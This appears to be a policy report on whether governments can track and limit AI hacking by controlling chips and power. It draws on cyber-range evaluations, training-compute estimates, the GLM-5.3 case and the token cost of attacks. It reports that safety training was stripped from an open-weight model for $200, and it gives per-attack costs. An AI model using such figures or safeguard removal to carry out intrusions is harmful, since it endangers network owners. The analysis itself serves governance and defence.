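# Computing power and electricity as limits on AI hacking, and whether governments can track and control them

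## Why look to chips and electricity to limit AI hacking?

Compute governance means using control over computer chips and data centres to observe or steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" refers both to the processing work that chips do and to the chips themselves. Governments already practise some forms of compute governance. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026, AI models became good at breaking into computer systems. The strongest of these models depend on specialised hardware that fills large buildings and uses a great deal of electricity, so some writers on AI policy argue that governments can watch and limit AI hacking by watching and limiting the hardware.

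### What the models can do

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in computer systems, exploit them and carry an attack through a network. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly do this against every major operating system and web browser, using flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, Anthropic chose not to release the model widely and gave access to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers so they could repair their systems first.

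Testers measure this kind of ability by seeing how far an attacker can get in simulated networks called cyber ranges. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models got through it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

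Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about that result. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Tests on real software and hardware also show more limited ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI models, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. The rating means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them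 without a person guiding each step.

AI hacking ability is improving quickly. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

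Attacks outside the laboratory look more ordinary. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It found nothing new about the weaknesses they exploit. So the best models are improving while more people attack with weaker ones, and these two developments rely on very different hardware.

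### Training, running and power

To train a model, a developer uses chips to process enormous quantities of text and code. The chips gradually adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts the material well. This computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that a training run achieves 30% of that. Training GPT-4 would then take some 2,100 years on a single H100, or about 39 days on 20,000 of them, at a rental cost of roughly $100 million.

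Electricity use rises with the number of chips. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips in such servers draw more than 25 megawatts (25,000 kilowatts), not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues compare the power use of big AI clusters in early 2024, up to dozens of megawatts, to that of tens of thousands of US households.

Running a finished model is called inference. A single copy needs far fewer chips than training does, perhaps a few dozen by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. But so many people use these models that inference takes up most AI compute. Amazon's cloud division put it at 90% of its own workload. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each token takes some computing, which is why many companies charge by the token. The AISI trend assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, or about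 1.9 million words.

How a developer releases a model determines who runs it. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. Customers send in requests, and the developer can log them, refuse them or cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, change and run on their own or rented chips. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released one in January 2025, and Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released. Its safeguards are also easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. In hacking, open-weight models trail the most capable closed models by four to seven months, according to AISI in July 2026.

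### The argument in four premises

The case for using compute to limit AI hacking comes down to this:

1. A model with strong hacking ability needs very large training compute.
2. Using such a model at a harmful scale needs large compute too.
3. Large compute is physical, comes from few suppliers and draws much power, so governments can see it.
4. Governments can act on what they see.

Therefore governments can track the capability and constrain it.

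In response to Mythos, Just Security argues for controls on compute. It describes compute as the most physical lever available and points to the handful of firms that make the chips and rent them out. It proposes that governments license training runs above a set amount of compute, and that developers assess a model's risks before they get access to the largest clusters.

Training compute matters for the small number of companies that make models today, while the compute needed for an attack matters for attackers, who may be criminal groups that have never trained a model. If strong models need huge training runs but attacks need little compute, governments can monitor the companies and still lose track of who is using a model once somebody steals it or publishes its weights.

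The argument also works only if dangerous hacking requires more compute than can escape notice. A government would probably notice a 25-megawatt site, but probably not a single ten-kilowatt server. Sastry and colleagues note that locating a data centre does not identify the models inside, and that most data centres also host non-AI work. Identifying the models would require the owner to monitor and report its customers' use, which raises privacy concerns.

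Whether governments can act depends partly on law and partly on political will. According to Just Security, when Anthropic held Mythos back, no regulator had the authority to demand it and no government could have stopped a wide release. The second point was soon out of date. In June, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), US officials banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. Those orders applied to particular models from two American companies, and officials didn't need to count chips to issue them. Control through compute would have to reach developers who are less visible or less obedient.

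The sections that follow test each premise.

### Four properties of compute

The general case for compute governance predates Mythos. In February 2024, Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made it for AI as a whole, based on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in big data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated, because a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips.

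The other ingredients of AI are harder to pin down. Data, algorithms and model weights are information, and people can copy information at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
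|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are the paper's own judgments. The last row is the most relevant to hacking. A trained model is rated "high" on concentration because few organisations can make a frontier model, but that no longer helps control a particular model once its weights are online.

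This problem is one of the main reasons the paper gives for governments to regulate the development of models as well as their deployment. It argues that individual copies run on relatively little compute, so it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running them. Sophisticated computer viruses are one of its examples of a harm that could spread far beyond the place where somebody used the model. The paper also predicts that compute governance will be less effective against small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to get. The argument for using compute to limit hacking therefore relies on compute more than the paper does, because it requires harmful use to be detectable as well as training.

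They also expect AI development to become "somewhat less governable" through compute each year. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, and a dollar buys more operations every year. Improved methods of splitting a training run between sites could also let developers use smaller data centres. But they argue that the strongest models at any given time are likely to stay with a few actors whom governments can regulate, because those models keep getting more expensive to train even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach.

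How reassuring that is for hacking depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of the defenders, control over the frontier matters a lot, because defenders with the newest models can find and fix flaws before anyone with an older model exploits them. But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a typical company's network, that level becomes cheaper to reach every year, however far ahead the frontier moves.

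*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) restates the case for governing AI through compute and warns that governments may have to monitor more and more compute as dangerous activities come to require less of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its user uses more compute when running it, for example by letting it make many attempts or reason at length. Some of the compute that a developer saves in training is then needed to run the model, and rules that cover only training will not count it.

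### Preventing, delaying and knowing

People who talk about "controlling" AI hacking through compute can mean quite different things by it.

The most ambitious aim is to prevent anyone outside an approved group from ever getting the capability. This requires every premise to hold for as long as the capability is dangerous, and mistakes are hard to undo. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that once an open model is out, or chips have left the country, policymakers may have no way to fix the problem.

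A more modest aim is delay. Just Security concedes that technology eventually spreads past any chokepoint, and defends chip controls as a way to gain time for better regulation. Even a short delay can help: Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start with Mythos might have been all that defenders such as Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, needed to patch their software. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restrictions gain time but doubts that withholding a single model gains much. On 30 April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI published results for a second developer's model, which scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. This is good evidence about the effect of withholding one company's model, but weaker evidence about limits on chips, because the rival was also a frontier developer and presumably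 had plenty of them.

A government may also want to know who has the capability or could soon build it. For this purpose, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large computing jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating AI chips as both a policy goal in itself and a step towards checking their use. According to the paper, governments could be confident that nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI if they had located nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were doing something else. This knowledge can be useful even to a government that restricts nothing, because it gives defenders some warning of who might have a strong model next. But a chip registry would mostly show who can train such a model, and would not show who has downloaded a finished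 one and is running it on a few rented servers.

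## How much computing does it take to train a model that hacks well?

A government can use a register of AI chips to identify who might build a dangerous model only if building one takes a lot of chips. The record-setting models probably did take a lot, since they were trained by Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have enormous data centres. But in August 2026 a Chinese company made its own model far better at hacking in under two months, without training a new base model. The base it used probably took a small fraction of the compute used to train the American models.

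### How hacking ability has grown

The doubling times above come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI tests models on a set of self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. At 80% reliability, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

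By April 2026 AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI can tell that both models beat the 4.7-month trend, but not by how much. The trend before April looks fairly solid. Leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering, implies 4.2 months for that related skill.

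The change is clearer on the cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

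AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs, where the earlier checkpoint had failed. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and never solved Cooling Tower. A model's hacking ability can therefore change a good deal between checkpoints, without a new name or launch.

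Hacking also involves several skills, and AI models haven't improved at all of them at the same rate. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, or working code that uses the flaw. It combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them on exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

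The evidence of a jump is much weaker for finding flaws. The 21 organisations Epoch AI looked at reported far more serious flaws after Mythos Preview arrived, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, had already run several AI scanners on their code before Mythos Preview, which found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

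Much weaker models can do some of this work too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight cheaper models the relevant code and detailed hints about two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight identified one flaw, but only one model fully identified the other. This is much easier than searching a whole codebase unaided, but it suggests that the compute needed for hacking ability depends heavily on the hacking task.

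### What the developers have disclosed

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Dangerous training runs are therefore hard to single out, since a run meant to produce a better programmer can also produce a better hacker. A government that wants to limit AI hacking by controlling compute has to deal with general-purpose training.

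Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into these models. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists GPT-5.5's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), written for European regulators, does say the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, first guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that training Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ FLOP, then lowered his guess to about 5 × 10²⁶. He started from Rainier, an Amazon computing project with about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in November 2025, and assumed that Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30% of their rated speed. A reader who replied to him started from a 300-megawatt site, assumed better use of the chips, and arrived at 1.3 × 10²⁷. Both estimates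 rest on assumptions about how Anthropic used the hardware, so the true number could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

The guess is at least in line with what other companies have done. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3 and a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

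Training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. AISI's hacking measure doubled every 4.7 months. The similar rates suggest that the extra compute may have produced the extra skill, but they don't establish it, because developers also improved their methods over the same period. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, in a passage quoted by *Over eight months of progress in two*, but keeps the details secret. More compute probably contributed too. Newer flagship models don't always take more compute, though. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

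### From operations to chips to megawatts

To turn a number of operations into something an inspector could look for, divide it by what one chip gets through during the run:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training)

The figures below use a rounded rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 and assume that a run achieves 40% of it (the utilisation), since chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Over a 90-day run, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, the chips draw about 45 megawatts.

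| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-class chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 160,000 | 225 MW |

The power figure per chip is reasonable but perhaps slightly low. The eight-chip server described earlier draws nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip before cooling. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. That comes to almost 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Using that figure would raise the 10²⁶ row from 45 to about 50 megawatts.

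The length of the run makes a bigger difference. Doubling it to 180 days halves the number of chips and the power draw, though the total electricity used stays the same. The GPT-4 example in the previous section needed over 25 megawatts because the training took only 39 days and ran at a lower utilisation. The same run needs about 6,400 chips and 9 megawatts if it is spread over 90 days at 40% utilisation. Developers have been training for longer, which Epoch AI finds accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

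Newer chips reduce the chip count further. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Each TPU therefore equals about 2.5 H100s in computing power, and a 10²⁶ run would need about 13,000 of them. Power falls by less, because faster chips usually draw more electricity. If each drew twice as much as an H100, the site would still need 36 megawatts. Developers can also train with less precise numbers, using eight binary digits instead of sixteen, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. This could halve both the number of chips and the power needed, if training works equally well at the lower precision.

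These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also run many experiments to find out what to train and how. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, compared with roughly $100 million for GPT-4's final run. A company that follows a method someone else has worked out can skip many of those experiments, so the first company to reach a given level of hacking ability pays for much more computing than the table shows.

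### The case of GLM-5.3

Developers make a modern language model in two main stages. Pre-training, described in the previous section, produces a base model. Post-training then improves particular skills, often through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Pre-training has traditionally taken most of the compute.

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its June model GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, confirms that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model and adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew.

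The model's hacking skill was partly intended, though. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Hacking suits this sort of training because a computer can easily check whether an exploit worked, so the model can practise at great length without a human marking its answers.

The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with leading American models:

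| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but press reports such as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attribute the same scores to Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The press label is more plausible. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic states that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. But the column's ExploitBench score of 78.0 is nearly twice that of Opus 4.8.

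GLM-5.3's narrow win on CyberGym means little. The test gives a model descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and asks it to trigger each flaw and crash the software. In its article on Mythos, Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague and says models have essentially no room left to improve on the test. Even GLM-5.2 was within seven points of Mythos 5.

The exploit tests are more informative. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and awards points for each step towards full control. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remain far ahead here, but GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym, and it beat Opus 4.8 on both. Z.ai tested its own model, with a single attempt per task on CyberGym and ExploitGym, so small differences shouldn't count for much, but these gains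 are large.

Training a model takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model of this generation, gives 28.5 trillion tokens of training text and 744 billion parameters, of which only 40 billion are active for any one token. Training it therefore took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion). On the assumptions above, that is some 2,200 H100s running for 90 days and drawing about 3 megawatts. The total compute is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and roughly a seventieth of Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview.

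This figure is for GLM-5. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are almost the same size, but Z.ai may have trained their base on more text. The figure also leaves out post-training. In its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai credits "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them", but doesn't give an amount. If post-training used as much compute as training GLM-5's base, the total would still be only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4,400 chips and 6 megawatts.

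Size alone doesn't determine how well Chinese models hack, either. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has about three times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, but it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests.

So premise 1 holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters would like. If these estimates are about right, training a serious hacking model still takes thousands of AI chips running for months, which a criminal group could not easily assemble. But training a model that beats Opus 4.8 at building exploits seems to take closer to 10²⁵ FLOP than to 10²⁶.

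### Learning from a stronger model

One common explanation for results like Z.ai's is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce similar text. The weaker model can pick up skills this way with much less trial and error, so the stronger model's developer has in effect paid for part of its training.

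If distillation explains most of what followers achieve, they still depend on large amounts of computing power, because somebody must first train the strong model they learn from. Limiting the biggest training runs would then slow the followers too. Governments and companies could also slow them without controlling chips, by restricting access to the strong model's answers.

In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that distillation was the main factor behind GLM-5.3. Copying answers doesn't give a company the practice environments for reinforcement learning, the infrastructure to run them at scale or the skill to combine them. Lambert credits Z.ai's engineering instead, and notes that Chinese companies may be buying practice environments from the same firms that supply American ones. He concedes that Chinese labs could use simple methods to extract the reasoning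 of frontier models on a large scale. His argument about what distillation can't supply is persuasive, but nobody outside Z.ai can say how much distillation went into the model. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 doesn't settle the question, because it uses "distillation" to mean training the model on its own earlier stages so that it keeps skills it has already learned.

Some developers train their models without distilling other companies' models. Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 this way, from scratch, and ranks it among the strongest models of its size at coding. Microsoft has plenty of compute, and coding scores don't directly measure hacking ability. But if hacking ability comes from coding ability, as Anthropic's experience suggests, blocking distillation would probably delay other developers without stopping them.

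### Falling requirements

The compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year, which helps followers even when they have no stronger model to learn from. Estimates of this fall, usually called gains in algorithmic efficiency, vary a lot.

Most of the older estimates are that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three or four a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a group of academics, in which the required compute halves every six to eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a factor of three a year, and calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*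 (2025) compares models' test results with their training compute and release dates, and estimates a factor of six, though alternative methods give anything from one to fifty.

Followers may reduce the compute they need faster than this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some level of general ability with less training compute than any earlier model. Its weighted average is a sixtyfold yearly drop in the compute needed. In the discussion of the paper, one reader points out that three of the ability levels taken alone imply a drop of 16 to 26 times a year, and another thinks sixtyfold is too high but agrees that threefold is too low for followers. Estimates based only on pre-training miss distillation and post-training, which a follower would use.

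The table applies some of these rates to Greenblatt's guess of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Mythos Preview. The power figures are for a 90-day run on H100s.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Power | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 75 MW | 3.6 years |
| 6× | 8 × 10²⁵ | 38 MW | 2.2 years |
| 16× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 14 MW | 1.4 years |
| 60× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4 MW | 11 months |

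If we count from April 2026, a developer could match Mythos Preview with 10²⁵ FLOP some time between spring 2027 and late 2029. The real uncertainty is wider, because the rates behind this range describe general ability rather than hacking. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

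The gains may not be equally available to everyone, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Most of the improvement it measures comes from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. An earlier estimate had put a decade of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper finds the factor could be as little as 20, less than the improvement in hardware over the same decade. A hobbyist with a few chips therefore shouldn't expect the reductions in the table, though a company with a few thousand might get much closer to them.

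### What large training compute buys

The clearest benefit is time, since in April 2026 only a company with frontier-scale resources had produced a model like Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could decide who got to use it first. Lambert thinks the leading American labs are further ahead than published scores suggest, because they spend months testing a model before release while Z.ai probably takes days. A later section covers how long open-weight models take to catch up, but Z.ai's August results came only four months after Anthropic's announcement.

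Large amounts of computing power also seem to help most with the hardest tasks. Models of very different sizes score about the same on CyberGym, while the biggest developers keep a wide lead in building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into working components and combine those into complete attacks. Some of the lead may come from better methods rather than more chips. GLM-5.3's progress on the same kind of task shows that post-training can close part of the gap without a new base model.

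Both advantages belong to whoever is currently ahead. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls three- to sixfold, then a year after a record-setting model appears, the newest model will use 15 to 30 times as much compute as it takes to reproduce the old one. By the estimates above, a fixed government threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Mythos Preview in April but missed GLM-5.3 in August.

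## How much computing does it take to run an attack?

Z.ai probably needed thousands of chips, running for months, to make GLM-5.3. Attacking a company's network with the finished model takes far less, roughly one server for a few hours. This counts against premise 2, which holds that using a strong hacking model at a harmful scale takes a lot of computing power. In published tests, a complete attack on a simulated network has cost as little as $50, and working browser exploits have cost about $1,000 each. But costs rise steeply for the hardest targets, so computing power still limits some attacks.

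### What a bigger token budget buys

A model that attacks a network works as an agent, which means that software carries out its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, often hundreds of times. Every step uses tokens, and testers cap the total so that a hopeless run eventually stops. With a cap of 2 million tokens, a model that would have succeeded after 20 million counts as a failure.

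AISI and Irregular measured the effect of larger computing budgets in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. Each ran frontier models from November 2025 or earlier on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both much more than usual. Models can only process a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed their earlier work, and Irregular did something similar.

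Newer models benefited from 10 to 50 times the token budget that testers normally allow, while older models gained less. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI warns that the samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the software around them.

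Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect using 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. It measured how long experts need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex when the budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. The increase may overstate the effect of the extra tokens, because Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. Retrying only those tasks would probably improve the result somewhat even on the old budget, since the model's earlier successes would still count.

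AISI repeated the exercise with newer models in *More compute, more capability*. With 2.5 million tokens, frontier models could handle tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, at 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, they could handle tasks of about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours. Among models from the past year, the trend in task length is also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The 4.7-month doubling time given earlier comes from the smaller budget, so it probably understates the progress available to an attacker willing to spend more.

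### Why the hardest tasks cost so much

In the first study, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The table extends this trend and uses a price of $0.85 per million tokens, the average for two of Anthropic's models in the range tests discussed below.

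| Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 million | $1.70 |
| 30% | 50 million | $43 |
| 50% | 660 million | $560 |
| 70% | 8.6 billion | $7,300 |

The last two rows are calculated, not measured, and a real curve would flatten somewhere. But they show how quickly the cost rises. Moving from 5% to 30% adds $41 per attempt, while moving from 50% to 70% adds over $6,700.

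The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's second study compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents solve some longer tasks, which would explain why success keeps rising gradually.

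AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. These figures grow faster with task length than the fitted exponent implies, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, provides a firmer figure: no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert work.

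Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget for each attempt is tiny, because almost every attempt fails, and also when the budget is huge, because much of the money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. It is lowest at a budget somewhere in between.

Logarithmic returns to computing make hard targets expensive to attack but do little to protect easy ones. A criminal who would be happy to break into any of a thousand badly protected companies can spend a moderate computing budget on each one and move on when it runs out. A spy agency that wants one particular well-defended network has to keep going, even though each further gain takes much more computing than the last.

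An attacker can also spend the tokens on several shorter attempts instead of one long one. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. If its runs were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and make the next one harder.

### What runs and exploits have cost

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for runs of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. The table lists these prices alongside an often quoted figure for Mythos Preview, which daily.dev repeats in its summary of a blog post about security spending.

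| Model | 100-million-token run | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | $85 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.01 |
| Mythos Preview, as quoted | $12,500 | $125 |

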